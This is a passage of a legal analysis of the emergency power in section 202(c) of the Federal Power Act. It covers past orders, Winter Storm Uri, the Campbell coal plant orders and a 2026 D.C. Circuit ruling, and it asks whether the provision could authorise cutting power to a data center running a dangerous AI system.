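The Secretary of Energy wanted Mirant's plant available, but the Clean Air Act limited its emissions, and section 202(c) did not yet specify which duty came first. The agencies worked out an arrangement for this one plant. Under a June 2006 consent order, Mirant sent the Environmental Protection Agency monthly reports of its monitored emissions. The Department of Energy also prepared a special environmental analysis of its emergency orders and extended the arrangement that November.

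In the FAST Act of 2015, Congress left the 1935 language alone but added rules for any 202(c) order that may conflict with an environmental law. The Secretary must limit such an order to the hours necessary to meet the emergency, keep it consistent with environmental law as far as practicable, and minimize environmental harm. The order expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake.

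In return, companies gained protection from liability under environmental law. If a company has to break a federal, state or local environmental law to comply with a 202(c) order, the law does not treat that as a violation. The company faces no civil or criminal liability under the environmental law, and private groups cannot bring a citizen suit. Under the statutory text that PJM (2024) reprinted for its members, the protection still covers past conduct if a court later sets the order aside.

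These rules would do little to protect a utility ordered to disconnect a data center. The 2015 amendment covers only liability under environmental law, so it would give no defense if the customer sued over a broken supply contract or a state regulator objected that the utility had abandoned its duty to serve. The 90-day limit might not apply either, because cutting off a customer does not normally conflict with an environmental law, though it might if the cutoff set dozens of diesel generators running at the site. Without that limit, the order would have no fixed end date and could last as long as the emergency continued, unless a court ended it sooner.

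Rolsma argues that the amendment and growing strain on the grid changed section 202(c) from a way to make quarrelsome utilities cooperate into a way for grid operators to run plants above their pollution limits. The orders since 2017 support this, though the change was not quite as sharp as this account suggests. Utilities in Texas and Wisconsin were already using orders for legal protection around 1950, but from regulation rather than pollution law.

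In April 2017 a 90-day order from the department let the Grand River Dam Authority, a state-owned utility in Oklahoma, run a coal unit that did not comply with the federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions. A fire and flooding had disabled two of the utility's other units, and it needed the coal unit to keep voltage steady until a replacement was ready. *Department of Energy Turns the Reliability Safety Valve* (Hutchins, 2017) identified the order as the first to deal with a reliability problem arising from the mercury rule.

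The Yorktown order followed in June 2017. Two coal units in Virginia did not meet the mercury rule, but the new transmission line that would make up for their loss was not finished. PJM asked for permission to keep using the units, and the department agreed, on condition that they run only when PJM needed them for reliability. The department renewed the order repeatedly, keeping it in effect until March 8, 2019, a total of 630 days, or seven 90-day periods. The Congressional Research Service calls this the longest event it found among the orders on the department's website. The 90-day limit required the department to review the order every three months but did not prevent it from renewing the order until the line was finished.

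From 2020 on, grid operators mostly asked for this kind of relief because of the weather. California's grid operator received an eight-day order during a heat wave in September 2020 and a 60-day order a year later. According to the Department of Energy's *2021 DOE 202(c) Orders*, wildfires, heat and drought had raised demand and reduced hydroelectric output before the second order.

### Winter Storm Uri

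The February 2021 order, issued between those two, is the most relevant to cutting off power because Texas utilities were disconnecting huge numbers of customers while it was in force.

On Sunday, February 14, forecasters expected temperatures in many parts of Texas to fall well below any in several decades. ERCOT predicted that winter demand would exceed even its most extreme seasonal forecast. The governor had already declared a disaster in all 254 counties. The Railroad Commission, which regulates gas in Texas, had given power plants higher priority for gas. The state's environmental agency had indicated that it would be lenient with plants that exceeded state emissions limits, and ERCOT had asked the public to save electricity.

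The owners of numerous plants had warned ERCOT that they could not run at full capacity without violating a federal permit, which state officials could not waive. ERCOT therefore applied to the Department of Energy that day. In its *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2021), ERCOT told companies in its market that it had applied because of the cold and the probable need for rotating outages in the coming week. In its application, it put those outages at up to 4,000 megawatts.

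David Huizenga, the Acting Secretary of Energy, signed Order No. 202-21-1 at 8:51 that evening, Washington time. He found that an emergency existed due to a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes". The order directed ERCOT to run the plants on an attached list when it needed them to meet demand, even if they exceeded limits on sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxide, mercury, carbon monoxide or wastewater. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2021) summarizes the order as authorizing specific units to operate at their maximum output.

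The conditions in the order, which the Public Interest Organizations also reproduce, were strict:

- Before using the listed plants, ERCOT had to exhaust the other resources reasonably available to it. These included imports, customers who had agreed to use less, and generators on customers' own premises, which the backup generation orders of 2026 would later bring to the fore.
- A plant could exceed a federal permit only while ERCOT had declared an Energy Emergency Alert at level 2 or 3. When the alert ended, it had to return to its limits immediately.
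- The extra power had to cost at least $1,500 per megawatt-hour, so that the market would use cheaper and cleaner power first.
- ERCOT had to tell the department every day which plants were relying on the order. Afterward it had to report their hours, their excess pollution and the net revenue that most of them earned from the extra power.
- Owners still had to buy any emissions allowances they needed.

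The order expired at the end of Friday, February 19. By then, the cuts ERCOT ordered had peaked at about 20,000 megawatts, five times what it had warned of, according to the joint inquiry that staff from FERC, NERC and the regional entities published that November. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power.

The federal order could not have prevented much of this. Frozen equipment and a lack of gas kept many plants offline, and relief from a pollution permit cures neither. Analysts writing at the time in the Congressional Research Service's *Power Outages in Texas* thought the emergency power was unlikely to affect the event, since Texas had so few lines for importing electricity. (They also wrote that the authority generally lasts 15 days, which is the limit in section 215A, not in section 202(c).)

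The order did not require ERCOT or any utility to disconnect customers. ERCOT did not need federal permission to do that, because grid operators shed load under reliability rules that apply all the time. Congress authorized mandatory national standards in 2005, and NERC took on its present role in 2006, according to *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025). Operators also have their own regional procedures. ERCOT was already planning for rotating outages when it wrote to the Secretary, and it said it hoped to avoid them. If Huizenga had refused the request, ERCOT could still have cut off the same customers, but it would have had somewhat less generation with which to reconnect them.

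Uri is therefore not an example of section 202(c) authorizing a blackout. Millions of people lost power during a 202(c) emergency, but the cuts were made under a different authority, and the 202(c) order was meant to limit how many people lost power.

### Whether any order withheld power

According to the Congressional Research Service, every order between 2000 and 2024 directed either the operation of particular generators or a temporary connection between the main Texas grid and its neighbors. The Cross-Sound Cable, a transmission line outside Texas, is an exception. The orders after Uri fit the description. They dealt with heat waves in California and Texas, a winter storm in December 2022 and Hurricane Milton in 2024, and each let plants exceed their permits.

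Some later orders discuss cutting demand. ERCOT's December 2022 application listed the steps it would take before relying on the exemption, and the order repeats the list. ERCOT would appeal to the public, call on customers enrolled in programs to reduce their load, have utilities lower the voltage slightly and tell batteries to stop charging. These measures fell under ERCOT's own arrangements, and the Secretary's order added generation once ERCOT had taken them. The stated aim of the Milton order, which let a Florida gas plant keep running at low output through the hurricane, was to avoid "adverse health and safety impacts to customers from shedding firm customer load".

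None of the orders in these catalogs, from 1941 through 2024, told a utility to withhold power from a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, no order on the department's website has tested whether the Secretary may tell a generator to reduce its output or stop. Its report describes the law as allowing the department to order "almost any change" in how the electricity system operates, but gives no example of an order to switch anything off.

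These orders would probably look much the same even if section 202(c) does allow the Secretary to order load shedding. Until the retirement-delay orders began in May 2025, the Department of Energy acted only at the formal request of a utility, a state or a grid operator, according to *The President and the Power Grid*. Utilities and grid operators could already disconnect customers in a shortage, so they had no reason to ask Washington for an order to do it. They asked for things they could not do alone, such as exceeding the limits of a federal permit or connecting to another grid without a change in their legal status.

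The lack of such orders means a little more for outside threats. Reliability rules exist to protect the grid, so officials who wanted to cut off a customer for some other reason would have had to look for a statute. None of them appears to have tried section 202(c) in more than eight decades of orders, including during World War II. But they can't have had many occasions to, because governments have usually had more direct ways to stop a dangerous business, such as a court injunction or a police raid. Cutting the power to a factory full of explosives also does not make it safe. A large computer system is unusual in that it stops without electricity.

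A court would still be likely to count the lack of precedent against the government. The Supreme Court has been suspicious of agencies that find large new powers in old statutes, and it considers both the history and the breadth of the authority they claim. The government could reply that every emergency power has a first use. The 2017 Oklahoma order, for example, was the first to apply section 202(c) to the mercury rule, and it was plainly within the department's field. But that order was new only in the regulation it set aside. It required a power plant to run because people needed the electricity, as the commission had required of Carolina Aluminum in 1941.

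## The coal plant orders and the 2026 ruling that narrowed "emergency"

On May 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant available, eight days before Consumers planned to close it. This was the first retirement-delay order. Like most earlier 202(c) orders, it required a power plant to run, but MISO had not requested the order. Wright was also responding to a longer-term decline in spare capacity, while earlier Secretaries had usually responded to a storm, a heat wave or broken equipment.

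Consumers had spent several years preparing for the closure. The D.C. Circuit said that MISO and the Michigan Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, had approved the plan. They found that the replacement sources would more than replace Campbell's output, at lower prices and with less pollution. Inside Climate News' *What Is an Energy Emergency?* reported that closing the plant was part of a strategy to save customers $600 million through 2040.

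Wright's evidence of a shortage came partly from MISO's figures. When it defended the order, the Department of Energy said that gas and coal plants totaling 1,575 megawatts had retired in MISO's region since the summer of 2024. That is slightly more than Campbell's capacity, which the department's *Order No. 202-26-22* puts at 1,420 megawatts. The results of MISO's 2025 auction, held to secure enough generating capacity for the year ahead, showed that new plants in the northern and central areas had not made up for the losses there and that the risk was highest in summer. But the same results "demonstrated sufficient capacity", so Wright could show that the region had less power to spare than before, not that it would run out.

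### Two executive orders

President Trump had already issued two executive orders on the subject. In one of them, Executive Order 14156, he declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a column on the Yale administrative law blog Notice & Comment, suggested that this declaration could support orders like Campbell's around the country. But the declaration cannot replace the finding that section 202(c) requires, because the Secretary has to make that finding.

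In Executive Order 14262, signed on April 8, 2025, Trump told the Department of Energy to speed up section 202(c) emergency orders when a grid operator forecasts that it will have to interrupt service to prevent a complete grid failure, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is close to the section's traditional use. He also told the department to identify the power plants critical to reliability and to use every available legal mechanism, including section 202(c), to keep them from leaving the grid. He set no time limit, so the department could read this as an instruction to keep plants open for years.

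Trump's order also called for a standard method of comparing supply and demand, which the department used in a July 2025 report. The report projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centers. Under the lower of two estimates of future supply, demand would exceed supply for 817 hours a year, up from 8.1. The department explained that grid operators would not let demand grow that far, so these figures are not a forecast of blackouts. It said the missing power represented data centers and other AI-related growth that the grid could not accommodate.

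### Six more plants

The department then issued orders delaying the retirement of six other plants, and it has extended all of those orders. The first was for Eddystone, a gas and oil plant in Pennsylvania. Orders for four coal plants followed later in 2025: Centralia in Washington state, Schahfer and Culley in Indiana, and Craig in Colorado. The department issued an order for Stanton, a coal plant in Florida, in June 2026. PJM supported the Eddystone order after it was issued, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that a grid operator had requested an order for any of the seven plants. When MISO and PJM approved the closures of Campbell and Eddystone, they had not identified any reliability risk specific to either plant.

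Some owners objected. CenterPoint wrote to ask the department not to renew the Culley order, according to the Sierra Club (2026), one of the groups fighting the orders. The company said keeping the plant open would require substantial investment in "an inefficient and increasingly unreliable asset", but the department renewed the order. By May 2026 another operator, Tri-State Generation and Transmission, had asked the department to reconsider its order and then gone to court (Rives, 2026).

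Keeping Campbell open cost $29 million in the first five weeks under the order, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Prolongs Illegal, Costly Coal Plant Extension*. Rives put the owner's losses at $180 million through March 2026, and Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, reported that the owner had spent more than $300 million by November. The owner's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the net cost was much lower, at $43 million, perhaps after subtracting money the owner had earned or recovered. The Sierra Club estimates the total cost to customers for the plants in all six states at more than $600 million, according to Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*.

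Customers in Michigan and ten other states have to cover Campbell's costs. FERC's *Order on Complaint* (2025) granted Consumers' request for a rule on how to divide them. Some parties had wanted FERC to wait for the litigation to end. FERC refused but said they could preserve their arguments for refunds in case the emergency order changed, according to Utility Dive.

### How much risk is too much

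Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a coalition of environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit. The court put the cases about other plants on hold until it decided this one, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The order had expired about nine months before the argument on May 15, 2026. Courts normally dismiss disputes about expired orders, but they make an exception when a dispute is likely to recur and too short-lived to review in time. Both sides asked the court to apply the exception, since a 90-day order will almost always expire before judges can rule on it.

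Robert Stander, arguing for the government, said that the Secretary did not have to wait for a blackout. He said Congress had given the Secretary "sole discretion" to decide "how much risk is too much risk" and how large a shortage had to be. He argued that Wright had to act in May because a closed coal plant is hard to bring back. His main evidence was a summer assessment in which NERC, the body that sets reliability standards, warned of elevated risk in the central United States.

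According to Notice & Comment, the challengers defined an emergency as "sudden, unexpected, imminent conditions requiring an immediate response". Benjamin Chagnon, arguing for the environmental groups, also disputed what NERC had meant. With a smaller surplus, MISO might have to import power from its neighbors, limit exports or ask customers to use less. Grid operators take steps like these at the lower alert levels to avoid cutting off customers' power. Chagnon said a driver approaching a red light uses the regular brake before the emergency brake.

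Judge Cornelia Pillard asked Stander what the "limiting factor" was in his reading. He answered that an order needed "substantial evidence commensurate with the scope of the order". This standard would limit the Secretary to dangers backed by strong enough evidence, but it would not limit the kind of danger. A Secretary with excellent evidence that an AI system was dangerous could meet it, so Stander's answer left open whether the danger has to involve electricity.

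Judge Robert Wilkins pressed Michigan's lawyer, Lucas Wollenzien, asking, "Is climate change an emergency?" Wilkins said many people would call it one, even though the worst damage lies in the future, because preventing that damage requires action now. If only early action can avert a disaster, it seems odd to deny that there is an emergency until the disaster arrives.

Wollenzien replied that state regulators, utilities, MISO and FERC already had ways to plan for such problems, and that section 202(c) was for cases with no alternative. He did not make the simpler argument that climate change is not in itself a shortage of electricity. The exchange was therefore about how soon a danger must arrive and who should deal with it. An AI system that officials believed would cause a catastrophe within hours would raise neither of Wilkins's difficulties, but it would raise the question Wollenzien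 did not address, which is whether a danger that is not itself a shortage of electricity can count as an emergency.

### How the court reached its decision

On September 11, 2026, the three judges ruled unanimously against the department, in an opinion written by Pillard. It was the first defeat for the orders delaying plant retirements, according to *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026).

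She started with the text, whose plain meaning, in her view, limits the emergency power to a risk of "a substantial energy supply shortfall" that needs immediate action. Section 202(c) does not contain the words "substantial" or "immediate", so these limits have to come from the ordinary meaning of "emergency" and from the causes that Congress listed. She quoted the full list, including "other causes", but did not read that phrase as removing the need for a supply problem.

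Pillard next considered where Congress had put the emergency power within section 202. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily. Section 202(b) lets FERC compel a connection or a sale of power, but only when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes after both and lets the Secretary act without a request. She concluded that Congress meant it to be "essentially the last alternative among the three".

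The sequence of the subsections alone is weak evidence, since legislators can put a broad power last as easily as a narrow one. Pillard also described section 202(a) as working through regional transmission organizations such as MISO, which did not exist in 1935. Her comparison of what the subsections do is more persuasive. If the Secretary could use section 202(c) for any shortage that someone might foresee years ahead, the department would have little reason to leave such problems to voluntary planning or wait for a request and a hearing under section 202(b).

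States decide whether companies may build, expand or close power plants, and Michigan had approved Campbell's closure. An emergency order overrides such decisions, so Pillard also reasoned that Congress must have meant the department to intervene only rarely, when states, utilities and regional operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". She wrote that the department's reading would let it "pick its preferred power sources" in any state. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) also quotes the court's warning about "frequent federal interventions" that would threaten the stability of the energy market.

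Finally, Pillard relied on history, writing that the federal government had always used section 202(c) for short-term crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. Some of the Federal Power Commission's postwar orders lasted too long to fit that description, so the department could fairly argue that the section has a longer history of use for slow-moving problems than the court allowed. But those orders connected neighboring power systems. They give little support for overruling a state's decision to let a power plant close, which is what the court objected to.

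### The holding and its wording

The court held that for section 202(c) to apply, the Department of Energy (DOE) must identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply", and the situation must be one that "calls for immediate action" from the department specifically, not just from the states. The circumstances behind the May 2025 order did not meet this test, so the court vacated the order.

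The challengers had argued that an emergency requires an imminent and unexpected shortage, but the court required only a risk that calls for immediate action. A more distant shortage could meet that test if it could be prevented only by acting now. Stander's point about the difficulty of restarting a coal plant could therefore help the government in another case, if the state had no adequate plan to replace the plant. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the ruling as deciding that planned retirements do not qualify as emergencies. That describes Campbell's case well, but the holding's wording does not rule out every order to delay a retirement.

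The Congressional Research Service also quotes another phrase from the court, "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". Reliability is broader than supply because it includes both having enough power and keeping the system stable when something goes wrong. For example, a very large data center that repeatedly and abruptly switches its computers on and off could make the grid's frequency swing, which would put reliability at risk even if the region had enough power.

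Under the "grid-reliability" wording, the Secretary could treat those swings alone as an emergency. Under the wording of the holding, the government would also have to argue that they could trip power plants and leave people without electricity. It could probably do so, since a blackout is plainly inadequate supply, but a company could dispute whether the swings were serious enough to cause one. A court would probably give more weight to the holding and read "grid-reliability" as shorthand for it.

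The difference could decide a case about a data center that disturbs the grid. But it would not help the government with an outside threat, because such a threat creates no supply or reliability problem.

### What the ruling implies for outside threats

The court decided only that the Campbell coal plant order was unlawful. Nobody in the case asked whether the Secretary could order a utility to disconnect a dangerous customer. Pillard wrote that section 202(c) gives the department limited authority to "briefly compel generation or interconnection". That wording does not mention stopping either one, but the order required a plant to run, so the court did not need to decide whether the Secretary could also forbid generation or interconnection.

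Even so, the court's holding would give a utility a strong argument against a shutdown order. The court required the harm to come from inadequate electricity supply, and in the data center example it would come from the computers.

The government's best reply would be that the court did not need to decide this, because both sides in the Campbell case accepted that the alleged emergency was a shortage of power. They disagreed about how urgent it was and whether the state or the department should handle it. A later court could treat the words about supply as dictum, a remark unnecessary to the result that therefore does not bind other judges. Judges outside the D.C. Circuit are free to disagree with the ruling either way.

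This reply is respectable but probably not strong enough. Pillard included the supply requirement in the holding and derived it from the text. The holding also agrees with what the same court wrote in the 1978 Richmond case. A judge who wanted to depart from it would need another reading of "emergency" in section 202(c), and the department has not offered one that extends beyond the power system.

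The rest of the test would be easier for the government to meet. A dangerous AI system might well call for immediate action. On whether the department in particular must act, the court contrasted the department with the states, not with the FBI or the military, so the government would not have to prove that no other federal agency could help. If a state refused to act against a data center that endangered the whole country, the government could say that the state was unwilling to respond.

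A utility could still use the court's reasoning about state authority to challenge an order from the Secretary to stop serving a retail customer. Pillard read the emergency power narrowly because it intrudes on the states' control of power plants. Section 201 also leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states, so the utility could ask for an equally narrow reading.

### The seventh Campbell order

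The ruling did not close Campbell, because a sixth order was already in force, from August 17 to November 14, 2026. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39*, Wright based the emergency on a sudden increase in demand "or" a shortage of electricity or facilities, along with other causes. The previous order had cited only shortages and other causes. The new wording covers more of the statutory list without committing to any one cause. That fits poorly with the ruling's expectation that the department identify a particular risk.

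On the day of the ruling, the Michigan attorney general, the environmental groups and other states asked the Department of Energy to reconsider the sixth order, according to the department's page on the order. The department did not decide the requests in time, and on October 15 it gave notice that they had failed by operation of law. Challengers must go through reconsideration before they can take an order to court.

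In late October the department asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Campbell case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported that a group of states led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had improperly limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". States are therefore on both sides of a case about state authority, and some evidently worry more about losing power plants than about federal orders to keep them open.

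Wright issued the seventh order on November 13. It runs from November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027, according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency* (2026). If it lasts its full term, the Campbell orders will have covered seven 90-day periods, the same number as the Yorktown orders. The Yorktown orders lasted only until a new transmission line was ready, but the Campbell orders have no comparable end point because the department has tied them to a general decline in spare capacity.

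Daly described the new order as defying the court. That is fair as a matter of policy, since the department is still doing what three judges found it had no authority to do. It is less clear as a matter of law, because the court vacated only the first order, which had expired long before. Under the ordinary rules for federal appeals, a timely request for rehearing also delays the mandate, which formally puts a ruling into effect. The environmental groups told Walton they were considering all their legal options. As of mid-November, the D.C. Circuit had not said whether it would rehear the case, which could still go to the Supreme Court.

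### Two bills in Congress

The proposed No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act (S. 4337) would amend section 202(c) to let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the relevant grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. The department would also have to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. Wright could not have issued the Campbell order on his own initiative under these rules.

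The Energy Bills Relief Act (H.R. 7977) would limit the power to emergencies that already exist or "will occur within 6 months". It would also make every emergency order expire after 90 days, whether or not it conflicts with an environmental law. The six-month limit would not prevent an order against an AI system that was already dangerous. The 90-day limit would matter more, because an order to disconnect a data center might otherwise have no fixed end date. Neither bill, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, would settle whether an emergency has to involve the electricity supply. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

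## Whether the power to require delivery includes the power to stop it

Once an emergency exists, section 202(c) lets the Secretary of Energy "require by order" temporary connections of facilities and the generation, delivery, interchange (exchange between utilities) or transmission of electricity. The Secretary chooses whichever of these "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The list does not mention disconnection. In wartime, the Secretary can act without finding an emergency but can still order only the things on this list.

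Whether the list nevertheless covers a cutoff depends a good deal on why the Secretary wants one.

### When supplying one customer means cutting off another

The government's best argument is that when power is short, an order to deliver it to some customers can cut off others. Suppose a utility has 900 megawatts available on a hot evening and its customers want 1,000, of which one data center wants 100. If the Secretary orders the utility to meet the demand of everyone except the data center, that takes all 900 megawatts, and the data center loses power even though the order does not forbid anything.

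The word "such" supports this argument, because the authority to require "such" delivery as best meets the emergency must include some choice about how much electricity goes where. The Federal Power Commission made that kind of choice in November 1941, when it directed electricity to the Pittsburgh Metallurgical Company without naming anyone who would receive less.

The Department of Energy accepted in 1981 that emergency orders can cause people to lose power. While the department was writing its regulations, the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group, raised the case of a utility that has to cut off its own customers to help a neighbor. The institute wanted the neighbor's customers to lose power first and get it back last. The department agreed with the concern in its explanation of the final rule in the Federal Register (1981). It generally expected that no helping utility would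 have to curtail service, but if cuts were unavoidable, the utility that had asked for help should make them first, and at least as deeply as the helping utility. The department did not propose to choose individual customers itself.

An order to supply some customers leaves another without power only while there isn't enough for everyone. By midnight, the other customers want only 700 of the 900 megawatts, so the utility can obey the order in full and have 200 left, twice what the data center needs. In the outside-threat example, the grid has ample reserves, so the Secretary would have to forbid delivery outright.

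### How far the department has already stretched the list

The Congressional Research Service's phrase "almost any change" is weak support for a power to cut off customers. It seems to cover disconnecting a data center, but it is a summary, and the same report treats even an order for a power plant to cut its output as untested, although grid operators sometimes need such cuts when plants in one area produce more than the local lines can carry.

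The department's recent orders are better evidence for a flexible reading. According to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026), the orders delaying coal plant retirements require grid operators to "take all measures necessary" to keep the plants "available to operate", which a plant can be without generating power. In May 2025 the department also ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around certain transmission lines, which is not one of the five things on the list. The government could argue that the list names the results the Secretary may require, and that the power extends to whatever steps produce them.

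In the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing*, opponents of a renewed order for the Eddystone plant argued that the department had no jurisdiction even to impose availability requirements. They also objected to the department's refusal to let Eddystone count as a capacity resource, meaning a plant that a region relies on to meet future needs. That refusal is a small example of a prohibition in a 202(c) order, but it was a side condition in an order to keep a plant ready.

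Suppose the courts accept all of these terms. Clearing shrubs and keeping a coal plant staffed both help electricity reach customers, and sometimes a cutoff can too. If abrupt swings in a data center's load threatened to trip nearby power plants, the Secretary could tell the utility to keep everyone else supplied and to take the necessary measures, including isolating the site. But cutting off a customer that is causing no trouble on a healthy grid does not help anyone get electricity.

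The government could also point to the 2015 amendments, which protect companies from environmental liability for any "omission or action" necessary to comply with an order. If a company can comply by omitting something, the Secretary must presumably be able to order it not to act. But a power plant that obeys an order to generate may also omit something, such as a pollution control step that its permit requires, which is the problem Congress was addressing. An earlier bill with much of the same wording, printed in *House Report 112-586* (2012), was titled the Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act.

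Other wording in the amendments weakens the government's case. Under the text reprinted in PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency*, the Secretary must ensure that an order that conflicts with environmental law "requires generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy only during hours necessary". Congress was still describing these orders as orders to supply electricity eighty years after the original Act.

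### Why "require" probably does not mean "forbid"

Requiring a delivery means making someone deliver. Suppose a city's flood ordinance let the mayor "require such deliveries of bread" as would best meet the emergency. The mayor could order a baker to send vans to the shelter, but few people would think the mayor could also forbid the baker to sell to a particular house when there was plenty of bread.

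Congress can sensibly grant a power to require delivery of electricity without granting a power to stop it, because the two have opposite effects on the customers who need the electricity. A government lawyer might reply that the greater power includes the lesser, but forbidding delivery is not a milder form of requiring it.

The next sentence of section 202(c) also suggests that Congress had supply in mind. If the parties affected by an order cannot agree on "the terms of any arrangement between them", the government may set the terms, including any "compensation" one party must pay another. This suits an order that makes one company send power to another. A shutdown involves no such transfer, although "compensation" could perhaps cover the utility's lost sales.

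The word "connections" adds little to the government's case. A power to order a temporary connection implies a power to end it. After an emergency, the 1981 regulations require companies to disconnect any temporary facilities that the department ordered them to build, normally within 30 days. This is the only disconnection the regulations provide for, and it only undoes what the department ordered. A data center normally gets its connection from a utility under state rules rather than through a department order.

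The Secretary also cannot force a utility to cut off power by canceling an earlier order. The department reserves the right to cancel its orders at any time, but canceling an order to deliver power only allows the utility to stop, and it can keep serving the customer if it wants to.

In the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Campbell coal plant, Judge Pillard also described the remedy as supplying power. She referred to compelling generation or interconnection, and she summarized what the department may order as "connection of facilities and provision of electricity". Cutting off a customer is the opposite of providing electricity. A later court could decide that her summary was incomplete, but it would have to find the authority to order a cutoff somewhere in the statute's text.

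### Laws and rules that name curtailment

Lawmakers and regulators can explicitly authorize cuts in service when they want to. Texas did so in Senate Bill 6 of 2025, which provides for curtailing very large electricity customers during load shedding. FERC did so in its 1996 model tariff for transmission companies, which defines curtailment as a cut in transmission service when the lines run short of capacity (Penniman and Turner, 1999, *A Jurisdictional Clash Over Electricity Transmission*).

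A Texas law passed 90 years later is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1935. The Food and Fuel Control Act of 1917 is a better comparison. As quoted in *The President and the Power Grid*, it provided for "governmental control" of fuel and other necessities, and control of a commodity naturally includes control over its use. Many members of Congress in 1935 would have remembered the wartime Heatless Mondays, but they gave the Federal Power Commission no comparable control over electricity.

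Officials also looked beyond section 202(c) when they wanted people to use less power during the Second World War. According to a local history from the La Crosse Public Library in Wisconsin, James F. Byrnes, the director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, called in January 1945 for curtailment of "all nonessential lighting and transportation" and for indoor temperatures no higher than 68 degrees. The commission had held its emergency power for more than nine years by then, but none of the known 202(c) orders imposed these limits. This is suggestive at most, because a campaign that covered transportation and heating was too broad for an electricity statute.

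Even the express provisions have a limited purpose. FERC's definition concerns a shortage of transmission capacity, and the Texas provision applies during load shedding. Neither gives a general power to cut off customers because of how they use electricity.

### Which companies the Secretary can order

Section 202(c) does not specify whom the Secretary may order, but under the 1981 regulation it can be any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electric power. An entity can be a private or public corporation, which the regulation calls a "utility", or a government agency, a municipality, a cooperative or an association of these. The company that runs the local lines plainly qualifies, but a company that only runs computers does not. An order to de-energize a data center would therefore go to its utility, or to a grid operator that would pass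 the instruction on.

But data center companies often own generators, and a large site may have its own substation. The definition could include them if read without the word "utility".

The history of the regulation suggests that it does not cover a data center with diesel generators for its own use. The American Hospital Association worried that the draft would apply to hospitals with cogeneration systems, which produce electricity and useful heat together. The department clarified the definition and explained that it exempted "hospitals and industrial cogenerators". Such a data center looks more like a hospital than a utility.

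However, the exemption comes from the regulations, and the statute itself may apply more broadly. In 1941 the commission ordered Carolina Aluminum, a manufacturer, to run its own hydroelectric plants. The Secretary could cite that order to argue that section 202(c) covers anyone with a generator. The backup generation orders of 2026 did not directly test that argument, because they were issued to grid operators rather than the generators' owners.

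If the site has its own generators, the Secretary would also have to forbid the owner to run them, and a power shortage does not support this second order. In a shortage, the Secretary would want the generators on, because a data center running on its own diesel leaves more grid power for everyone else. An overloaded line can be a reason to turn a generator down, but only if that generator sends power into the grid.

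State authority over power plants is also an obstacle. Pillard described section 202(c) as a limited way to "sidestep" that authority in order to compel generation. An order to shut down a generator would sidestep it to stop generation. The extreme case is a data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection, because it has no utility for the Secretary to order.

### State control of retail service

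Ordering the utility to cut off a data center would interfere with retail service, which the states regulate. The Eighth Circuit dealt with a related conflict in *Northern States Power Co. v. FERC* (1999). FERC had required utilities to treat their own retail customers and outside wholesale customers alike when a lack of transmission capacity forced cuts. Northern States Power asked FERC whether it might have to cut off its own customers to keep serving outsiders, even after exhausting its alternatives. FERC refused to rule that out. The court held that FERC had exceeded its authority by trying to regulate cuts to retail service.

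Penniman and Turner, two energy lawyers, thought the court's answer was "exactly backwards" and would let states interfere with interstate transmission. FERC argued that it regulated only that transmission and did not prescribe retail cuts. That is a reasonable defense of what FERC did, which was to set a rule for sharing limited capacity. It would not support an order to disconnect a named data center, because that order would directly prescribe a retail cut.

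The case is not decisive, because FERC was using its ordinary powers. Section 201 allows exceptions to state authority where the Act specifically provides them, and section 202(c) provides some. The government would have to show that cutting off a retail customer is one of them, which is hard because the clause does not mention cutting anyone off.

The federal government has a better claim to jurisdiction over a data center that takes power straight from a high-voltage line. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Wright asked FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Invokes Rare Authority to Direct FERC to Accelerate Grid Access*, former FERC chair Mark Christie called the proposal "an unprecedented expansion of federal control". But the proposal disclaimed federal authority over connections behind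 a customer's meter, and the Energy Department maintained that states would keep control of retail sales and local distribution.

Federal jurisdiction over the line would answer the objection that only a state may regulate the connection, but it would not be enough to let the Secretary stop delivery. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require transmission and does not mention a power to prohibit it.

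### Which reading is strongest

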